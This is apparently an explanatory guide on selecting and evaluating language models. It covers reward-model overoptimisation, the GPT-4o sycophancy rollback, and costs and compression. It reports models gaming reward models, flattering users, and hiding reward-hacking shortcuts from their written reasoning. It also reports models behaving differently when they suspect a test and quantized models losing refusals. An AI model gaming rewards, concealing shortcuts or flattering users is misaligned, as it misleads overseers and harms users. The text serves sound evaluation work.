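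A developer comparing two datasets or training recipes needs several training runs of each, because a single run may have done well by chance of its random seed. If the candidates are finished checkpoints, the developer only needs to repeat the test, because the seed's effect is already part of each model.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, can also affect the results. The Llama models had higher average harmfulness scores at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single run could have suggested the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for the Mistral models. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing a model at all the sampling settings its users can choose.

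A count of refusals also leaves out how harmful the other answers are. The team scored answers to hate-speech requests for toxicity, using a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Fine-tuning on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average, and their toxicity varied more. The Llama model complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less. Two candidates with the same harmfulness score can therefore do different amounts of harm.

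### When a higher reward means worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far developers can optimise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of ratings, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

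As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and π the optimised one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

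With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

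For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the divergence is 4 and n is about 150. If a developer samples 22,000 answers per question instead, d rises to 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. The extra computation produces a worse answer with a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

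Larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

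If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, only by less than expected. The gold score fell instead, which suggests either that the noise is not independent and normally distributed or that the reward model has flaws that optimisation can exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak's position must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. A stopping point that worked for one reward model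 may therefore be wrong after retraining.

If the candidates are checkpoints from one RLHF run, choosing by proxy reward will usually favour the last one, even if the best came much earlier. The reward curve doesn't show which checkpoint was best, so a developer needs judgements from another source, such as new human ratings of answers from several checkpoints.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

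Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as human raters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this leaves out how far apart its scores are. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model r gives to a language model's own answers to a question:

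$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Suppose a model usually gives one of three answers to a question, one bad, one acceptable and one good, each equally often. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 respectively. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00007, so training makes the good answer more likely only slowly. Reward model B scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the variance is 0.13, so training quickly makes the good answer more likely.

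RLVR groups in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, are the extreme case, with a variance of zero.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a language model, while a very inaccurate one can be fast. That proof uses a simplified model that adjusts the probability of each answer separately, so they also ran experiments on real language models.

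Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six reward models, using a seventh as the true reward. Five differed in how much of their training data came from the Pythia model's own answers. The sixth ranked every answer perfectly, but the researchers had compressed its scores so that they barely differed. The table compares the six after adjustment to a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
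|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | **.630** | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | .616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | .555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | .438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No own answers | .314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | .111 | **100%** | **100%** |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training questions, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of .83 with variance and −.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Six reward models are a small sample, and the artificial sixth one partly explains the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of .94.

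Accuracy still matters, especially in long runs. A reward model with high variance pushes the language model strongly towards the outputs it scores highly, even if those outputs are bad. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true reward. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained, so no single ranking suits every developer.

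Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on answers from models other than the one being trained. Of the five ordinary reward models in the table, the one that scored highest on this measure had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the Pythia model's own answers. A developer choosing a reward model can make a more relevant comparison by sampling answers from the language model about to be trained and measuring both accuracy and variance on them.

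### Reward-model benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check how far a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

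Benchmark scores were a good predictor of how well reward models performed in best-of-N sampling. The team had a language model generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at .87 with the quality of the chosen answers. If the scores are roughly normal, the benchmark would correctly rank about 84% of pairs of reward models for this use.

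The benchmark was a much weaker guide to RLHF results. The team trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced models that scored about as well as the DPO version, so choosing a higher-scoring reward model within that range gained little.

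Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the language model being trained. They had started from a different version of the underlying model than that language model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the developer's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

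Best-of-N compares a fixed set of answers, so a correct ranking is enough, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. RLHF changes the language model, which then produces answers that may be absent from the reward model's training data. A developer can use the benchmark to rule out weak reward models for RLHF, but needs short training runs to choose among the rest.

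### Collecting new preferences after each round

Developers can deal with unfamiliar answers by collecting ratings of them. In iterated RLHF, they sample answers from the latest model, collect new preferences, retrain the reward model and optimise again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on a language model with 410 million weights. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a larger reward model simulated the human raters.

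Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the proxy's scores came closer to the true reward. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the model had moved far from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every variant the team tried.

Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, although the computation grows with every round. Sampling a fixed number of preferences from all rounds, or using only the latest ones, was less effective. Starting each round from the original SFT checkpoint was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Developers should therefore keep the SFT checkpoint after RLHF begins,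 and should not assume that further training will repair a model that has learned to exploit its reward.

Late in each round, the distributions of proxy and true rewards moved further apart, a change that comparing averages can miss. The experiments used very small models and simulated raters who never got tired or disagreed with each other. The number of rounds a large model with human raters would need is still unknown.

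### GPT-4o and user approval

User ratings bring a different problem, because people may prefer answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the effects, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

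The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment without published measurements, so how much each change contributed is unclear.

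Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

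The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both the reward and the test. Its agreeable answers could also please users in the moment but harm them later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

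OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. The case is also a reason to repeat behaviour tests on a merged model when its improvements were tested separately.

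### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A behaviour measure can also fail because training changes what a model reveals. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. In one run, Google measured how such signs can disappear when training acts directly on the model's written reasoning.

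Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

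If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while a count of suspicious words fell by more than half. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest such words would have favoured one with more unmentioned shortcuts.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though the evidence is from one small run. Developers who want to use written reasoning to measure behaviour therefore have a reason to keep it out of the reward. They also need to check the finished work for shortcuts, since the model may take them without mentioning them in its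 explanation.

### Building a behaviour score for selection

A score suitable for choosing between models has to cover several behaviours, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. The table lists four, based on the cases above. Tests for other products will differ.

| Behaviour | What to measure | What a simpler score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | How often the model helps, and how harmful the help is | Equal refusal rates with different amounts of harm |
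| Helping with harmless requests | How often the model refuses | A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score |
| Disagreeing with users when they are wrong | How often the model endorses a false claim or a bad plan | Users may rate agreement highly |
| Reporting its own work honestly | Shortcuts in the finished work, and how many of them the model mentions | Fewer admissions can mean more concealment |

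Reporting these results separately and setting a minimum for each is safer than averaging them. In an average, a large gain in helpfulness could hide a rise in sycophancy from the developer.

The number of repeated runs should depend on the smallest difference that would change the decision. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is that difference, then a gap of Δ equals two standard errors when each candidate has

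$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With the standard deviation of 3.9 points estimated for the most variable recipe, detecting a 5-point difference takes about five runs of each candidate, and a 2-point difference takes about 30. A developer who can't afford 30 runs should treat candidates within 2 points of each other as tied.

The prompts should be new to the models. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of theirs from unpublished conversations with real users and checked all of them for overlap with twenty common tests. A developer can also use requests from its own users, if they consent. It should save some of these prompts for the final comparison, so that they have not already influenced which models remain.

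People should check the automatic judge on a sample of each candidate's answers. SORRY-Bench's judge agreed well with human labels in its original tests, scoring 81% on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. But it may be less accurate on a newly fine-tuned model whose answers differ from those it learned from, just as a reward model can be less accurate on a new model's output. People should also test each candidate without a fixed list of faults to look for. In the GPT-4o case, only this kind of testing gave any warning. Asking testers to record their concerns before they see the scores, and agreeing beforehand which concerns can stop a release, would make their warnings harder to dismiss.

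Measuring behaviour after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can catch many problems early. Google DeepMind researchers found that most of the safety-relevant properties they studied in Gemini seemed to come from pre-training and SFT combined, with little from reinforcement learning. They caution that other model families may differ, and OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's problems to a later stage of training. Developers should therefore also test the final model, and test it again after quantization, because compression can change safety too.

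### Models that suspect a test

All of these measures depend on a model behaving in a test as it would with a user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. This makes a good score harder to interpret, because the model may behave well in general or only when it suspects a test.

Behaving differently in tests can also change how candidates rank. Suppose that model A behaves badly in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others, and that it recognizes 80% of tests. Its measured rate is 2.8%, less than half that of model B, which behaves badly 6% of the time in all circumstances. But in real use that A doesn't classify as a test, A is worse, at 10% against 6%. Repeating the test would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

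Developers can reduce the problem by using tasks that closely match real use and by recording how often each candidate mentions that it might be in a test. If one candidate mentions this much more often than the others, its lead on behaviour scores is less trustworthy. A low rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. After a limited release, developers can check more directly by comparing test results with a reviewed sample of the model's real conversations, but this check comes late and can miss rare behaviour.

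## Measuring the cost of running a model and retesting it after compression

A model that does well on accuracy and behaviour tests can still be too slow or too expensive to use. Different measures of cost can rank the same models differently. Developers also compress models to save money. Compression can change a model's answers, so earlier test results may not apply to the compressed model that users get.

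### Measures of cost

The number of weights determines how much memory a model needs, and the server needs more memory for the text it is processing. For each token, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights but uses only a few of them to process each token.

Latency measures speed for one user, and throughput measures it for the whole system. Providers charge a price per token, so the cost per request depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Cost per solved task is the total cost divided by the number of tasks the model gets right.

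*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) measures what six open models cost to run on a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and compares those costs with what providers charge for the same models. The table also shows how much memory and arithmetic each model needs, calculated from its number of weights.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory at 16 bits | Operations per token (billions) | Own server, per million tokens | Provider, per million tokens |
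|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 | 52 GB | 8 | $0.067 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 794 GB | 34 | $0.142 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 470 GB | 44 | $0.162 | $2.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 54 GB | 54 | $0.181 | $3.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 62 GB | 62 | $0.192 | $0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 64 GB | 64 | $0.196 | $0.52 |

Ranking the models by the amount of arithmetic they do gives the same order as ranking them by cost on the server, though they differ less in cost than in arithmetic. The number of weights is a poor guide to cost. The largest model has 397 billion weights but is the second cheapest to run because it uses only 17 billion of them for each token. It does need about 13 times as much memory as Gemma 4 31B. The order by provider price is different again. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B cost nearly the same to run, but providers charge almost ten times as much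 for the Qwen model.

The server figures assume constant use. Wani and colleagues estimated that buying and running the machine for five years would cost $1.013 million, then divided the cost per second by the number of tokens it produced per second. If the machine is idle half the time, each token costs twice as much. Gemma 4 31B would therefore be cheaper on the server only if the machine were busy more than about half the time, while Qwen3.5-397B would need it to be busy only 4% of the time. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers. A buyer should redo the calculation with a realistic estimate of its own use.

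Latency and throughput need separate measurements. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router, a small model that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to answer it correctly. Handling short requests one at a time, the router typically took 3.2 milliseconds for each and completed 310 per second. In batches of 64, it completed 739 per second, but each batch took 86 milliseconds. Of two larger routers the team tried, the one with 150 million weights used more memory than the one with 184 million, and was slower on short inputs but faster on medium-length ones.

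### From list price to the bill

Agarwal and colleagues also measured what eight language models cost on real requests. Each request required the model to call a software tool with exactly the right arguments. The table shows results for 9,746 test requests. The last column is calculated from cost and accuracy.

| Model | List price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per 1,000 requests | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
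|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | **$0.29** | 67.8% | **$0.43** |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | **$0.05 / $0.15** | $0.35 | 64.9% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $0.95 | 70.0% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $1.28 | 72.3% | $1.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $0.60 / $3.00 | $1.61 | 36.4% | $4.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $3.33 | 72.5% | $4.60 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $1.75 / $14.00 | $6.62 | **75.6%** | $8.75 |
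| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $11.33 | 74.6% | $15.18 |

Qwen-3.5-9B has the lowest list price, but over the full collection of 99,125 requests it cost 29% more per request than GPT-5-nano. Its tokenizer splits the same text into about twice as many tokens, and it also writes about 10% more output. About three-quarters of GPT-5-nano's billed output tokens are reasoning that the user never sees.

Which model is cheaper depends on the type of request. On one set of simple single-turn requests, Qwen was cheaper, at $0.06 per thousand against $0.08. On long conversations it cost $15.00 against $10.30, because a conversation can take up to 21 calls and each call sends the earlier text again. Long conversations were only 1.5% of the test requests but made up more than half of the bill for both models. A developer should therefore measure cost on a sample with the same share of long requests as real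 use, and account for any discount for repeated input. Cached input costs 90% less for the OpenAI models, and caching cut the router's bill on long conversations by 65%.

Accuracy changes the picture again. Kimi-K2.5 costs half as much per request as GPT-5.4-mini but almost as much per correct answer, because it fails nearly two-thirds of the time. Even cost per correct answer assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond its own bill. If someone has to repair each failure, the expected cost of a request with price c, accuracy a and repair cost h is

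$$c + (1-a)h$$

By this measure, GPT-5.3-chat becomes cheaper than GPT-5-nano once a repair costs more than about eight cents. A tool call that orders the wrong number of shares could cost far more.

### Tokens spent on reasoning

Developers can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Wani and colleagues propose a Token Economy Score to measure whether the extra tokens are worthwhile:

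$$\text{TES} = \frac{\text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{tokens with reasoning} \,/\, \text{tokens without}}$$

A gain of five percentage points for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1, which the team treats as breaking even. It applied the score to 151 results from seven tests. Reasoning was most worthwhile on competition mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, where each step depends on earlier ones. It was least worthwhile on tests of knowledge, because thinking longer rarely supplies a fact the model doesn't know. In the typical reasoning run, reasoning tokens accounted for about 95% of the cost.

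The break-even point of 1 is a convention, and ranking settings by the ratio can favour small gains. A setting that adds 3 points for 1.5 times the tokens scores 2, while one that adds 12 points for 8 times the tokens scores 1.5. A developer whose failures are expensive might prefer the larger gain.

The same calculation can compare one level of reasoning effort with the next. The token increases in the table are approximations calculated from the published scores.

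| Model | Test | Effort | Change in accuracy (points) | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025, mathematics | Medium to highest | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro, knowledge | Medium to highest | +1.5 | 6 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench, programming | Medium to highest | -0.5 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond, science | High to highest | -1.7 | 2.7 times |
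| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | High to highest | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two falls come from overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. The falls could also be noise, since 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions amounts to three or four answers. The gain on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions, is probably real, but a developer would pay for six times as many tokens to get it. The team recommends starting at medium or high effort and going higher only if a test on the developer's own tasks justifies it. The effort setting is therefore part of the candidate, and testing a model at the highest setting is not a proper test if it will be deployed at a lower one.

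### Training and serving over a model's lifetime

A developer who trains a model pays for training once and for serving with every request. To predict a token, the model does about two operations per weight. In training, it also has to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. A model with N weights, trained on D tokens, that processes T tokens for its users therefore needs about

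$$C \approx 6ND + 2NT$$

operations over its lifetime. Serving takes more than training once 2NT exceeds 6ND. Dividing both sides by 2N gives T > 3D, so the size of the model doesn't matter. If a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens, serving overtakes training after 6 trillion tokens, or 300 days at 20 billion tokens a day. T includes the tokens in users' prompts, which the model also has to process.

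Suppose a developer is choosing between two equally good models, one with 14 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion weights trained on 6 trillion. Training the smaller model takes 2.5 × 10²³ operations, compared with 1.7 × 10²³ for the larger one. But the smaller model uses 14 billion fewer operations for each token served, so a developer who compared only training computation would choose the model that needs more computation in total once it has served more than about 6 trillion tokens.

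The formula is an approximation that leaves out failed runs, the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, and the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the weights used for each token. Operations don't convert into money at a fixed rate, because a GPU that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

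### Choosing size, data and number of samples together

The formula treats the number of served tokens as fixed. Some applications generate several answers to each question and keep a correct one, so the number of answers is another choice. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose it together with the model's size and training data. They set one budget for training and another for serving, and look for the lowest loss L within both:

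$$\min_{N,D,k} L(N,D,k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}},\quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{serve}}$$

Here k is the number of answers per question. With a serving budget of 140 billion operations per token, a developer could generate one answer with a 70-billion-weight model or ten with a 7-billion-weight model. A smaller model allows more attempts, but each is less likely to succeed.

The team predicted the result in two ways. The simpler one adds a term for the number of answers to the usual formula for pre-training loss:

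$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The loss here is the negative logarithm of pass@k. The other method predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. Calculating pass@k from a model's average accuracy would overestimate it, because extra attempts rarely help on a question that the model almost never solves.

Both methods recommend much smaller models, trained on far more text, than the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight. To test this, the team fitted the formulas to 85 ordinary models and predicted the results of 21 heavily overtrained ones. The simpler method had an average error of 2.8% and the other 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

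The small models also scored higher in direct comparisons with the same two budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million weights reached 49.9%, while the best conventionally trained model, with 455 million, reached 27.3%. The small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight and had about 27 attempts at each question, compared with about two attempts for the larger model.

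Springer and colleagues found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which could have cancelled this advantage. Roberts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on three sets of questions and tested them again. The table gives pass@k for the best overtrained model, then for the best conventionally trained one.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
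| SciQ | **1.20%** / 0.22% | **66.8%** / 57.6% |
| OpenBookQA | **1.40%** / 0.30% | **2.60%** / 0.38% |
| ARC-Easy | **0.14%** / 0.07% | **8.20%** / 3.40% |

The overtrained models still performed better. The best amount of overtraining under the formulas was somewhat lower after fine-tuning than before, which fits Springer and colleagues' result, but it remained far higher than under the usual rule. The two findings are compatible because extra attempts can make up for a smaller gain from fine-tuning.

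This evidence has limits. No model had more than 901 million weights, and none did well on any of the three tests except SciQ. The serving budget also assumes that every answer is equally long, though models vary a lot in how much they write. Most importantly, pass@k counts a question as solved if any answer is correct. That suits code with automatic tests, but a chat user who gets a single reply doesn't benefit from 26 other attempts unless something can pick out the right one.

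### How rounding changes answers

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. With a step size s and an offset z, a weight x becomes

$$Q(x) = s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{x-z}{s}\right) + z$$

Four bits allow 16 values and three bits allow eight. With an offset of zero and a step of 0.1, 4 bits can cover the weights 0.62, -0.37, 0.08 and -0.72, which round to 0.6, -0.4, 0.1 and -0.7. At 3 bits, the step has to be about 0.2, and the same weights round to 0.6, -0.4, 0 and -0.8. One unusually large weight makes the rounding errors larger. If the group also contained a weight of 7, the 4-bit step would have to be about 1, and the original four weights would round to 1, 0, 0 and -1.

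Suppose the model adds these four weights to get its score for answer A, and answer B scores -0.50 both before and after compression. The original weights add up to -0.39, so the model chooses A. At 4 bits they add up to -0.40, and the choice stays the same. At 3 bits they add up to -0.60, and the model switches to B. Compression is therefore most likely to change the model's choice when the answers' scores were close to begin with.

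Some of these changes turn a right answer into a wrong one and others do the opposite, so they can cancel out in the average. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and compression makes it lose 50 of those but gain 45 others, its accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.5%. But at least 95 answers have changed, and users who relied on the 50 lost ones are worse off. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by less than 2% while 5% to 16% of answers changed.

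Changes in a model's answers are less likely to cancel out when they mostly go in one direction. If fine-tuning taught a model to refuse dangerous requests and rounding its weights weakens that training, most of the changes will be from refusing to helping. An accuracy test contains few such requests, so its score may hardly change.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a compressed model that keeps its quality also keeps its safety. The study covers 51 versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights. It measures quality by comparing the models' text with reference answers, and safety by refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards.

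Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points but its quality did not fall by more than 2. Nine versions met this definition and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 versions that used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit quantization. The table lists these seven, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts.

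| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |

A developer who tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all seven. A fixed rule could not have corrected for this, because each quality measure moved in the same direction as each safety measure in some models and in the opposite direction in others.

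Milder compression did much less harm. In the GGUF format, which many people use to run models on their own computers, the 8-bit, 6-bit and 5-bit versions changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, according to a judge model. The 4-bit versions also stayed within 2.7 points, though one of the six failed the study's wider checks. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone does not determine the damage.

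The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For the 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B, the rate found by searching for typical refusal phrases differed by 65 percentage points from the rate found by a judge model. A developer should use the same method before and after compression and read some of the answers. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten worrying versions kept their classification. But both judges were language models and could make the same mistakes.

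Kadadekar also looked for a quicker warning sign. Four measurements of the models' internal workings failed to separate the dangerous versions from the others. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all ten dangerous versions and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the score's features and cut-off using the same models, so it needs validation on new ones before a developer can use it to skip any safety tests.

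### Medical questions

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models with 7 to 8 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The study used GPTQ throughout and tested medical knowledge, open-ended advice and refusals of harmful medical requests.

After compression to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance examination questions, fell from 29.7% to 29.2%, a relative drop of 1.7%. Its refusal rate on 450 harmful requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, a relative drop of 17.8%, which means about 30 more unsafe answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to repeat the safety test.

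MedMCQA is a weak test here because its questions have four options, so if a model starts near the 25% expected from guessing, its score can't fall much further. Qwen2.5-7B did much better on MedQA, another medical examination, and fell only from 59.6% to 58.9% after compression, which is better evidence that its accuracy held up. The drop in refusals is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

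Results for the other models varied. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at 4 bits and kept its MedQA score, but its score for open-ended advice fell from 0.494 to 0.380. The models graded their own advice in that test, so compression may have changed the grading too. BioMistral-7B, which has extra medical training, kept its MedQA score and lost 19.7% on MedMCQA, though it had started below chance.

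Compression to 8 bits was mostly harmless. No model lost more than 1.9% on the multiple-choice tests. The largest drop at 8 bits was 9.4%, for Qwen2.5-7B on advice about emergencies, but that result comes from only 19 cases.

The team tried to repair the damage by changing the small sample of text that GPTQ uses to decide how to round the weights. When they replaced the general sample with medical questions from MedQA's training set, Llama3-Med42-8B's score on MedMCQA rose from 27.2% before compression to 56.1%, but its score on MedQA itself fell from 61.0% to 26.6%. Two 4-bit versions of the same model can therefore behave very differently, so a developer has to test the exact version they will deploy.

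### Stereotypes at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal used questions that can't be answered from the information given. A question might mention two people of different ages and ask which is forgetful, without giving any evidence. The right answer is always that it is impossible to know. They asked three models 12,148 such questions, five times at each of five levels of precision, for a total of 911,100 answers.

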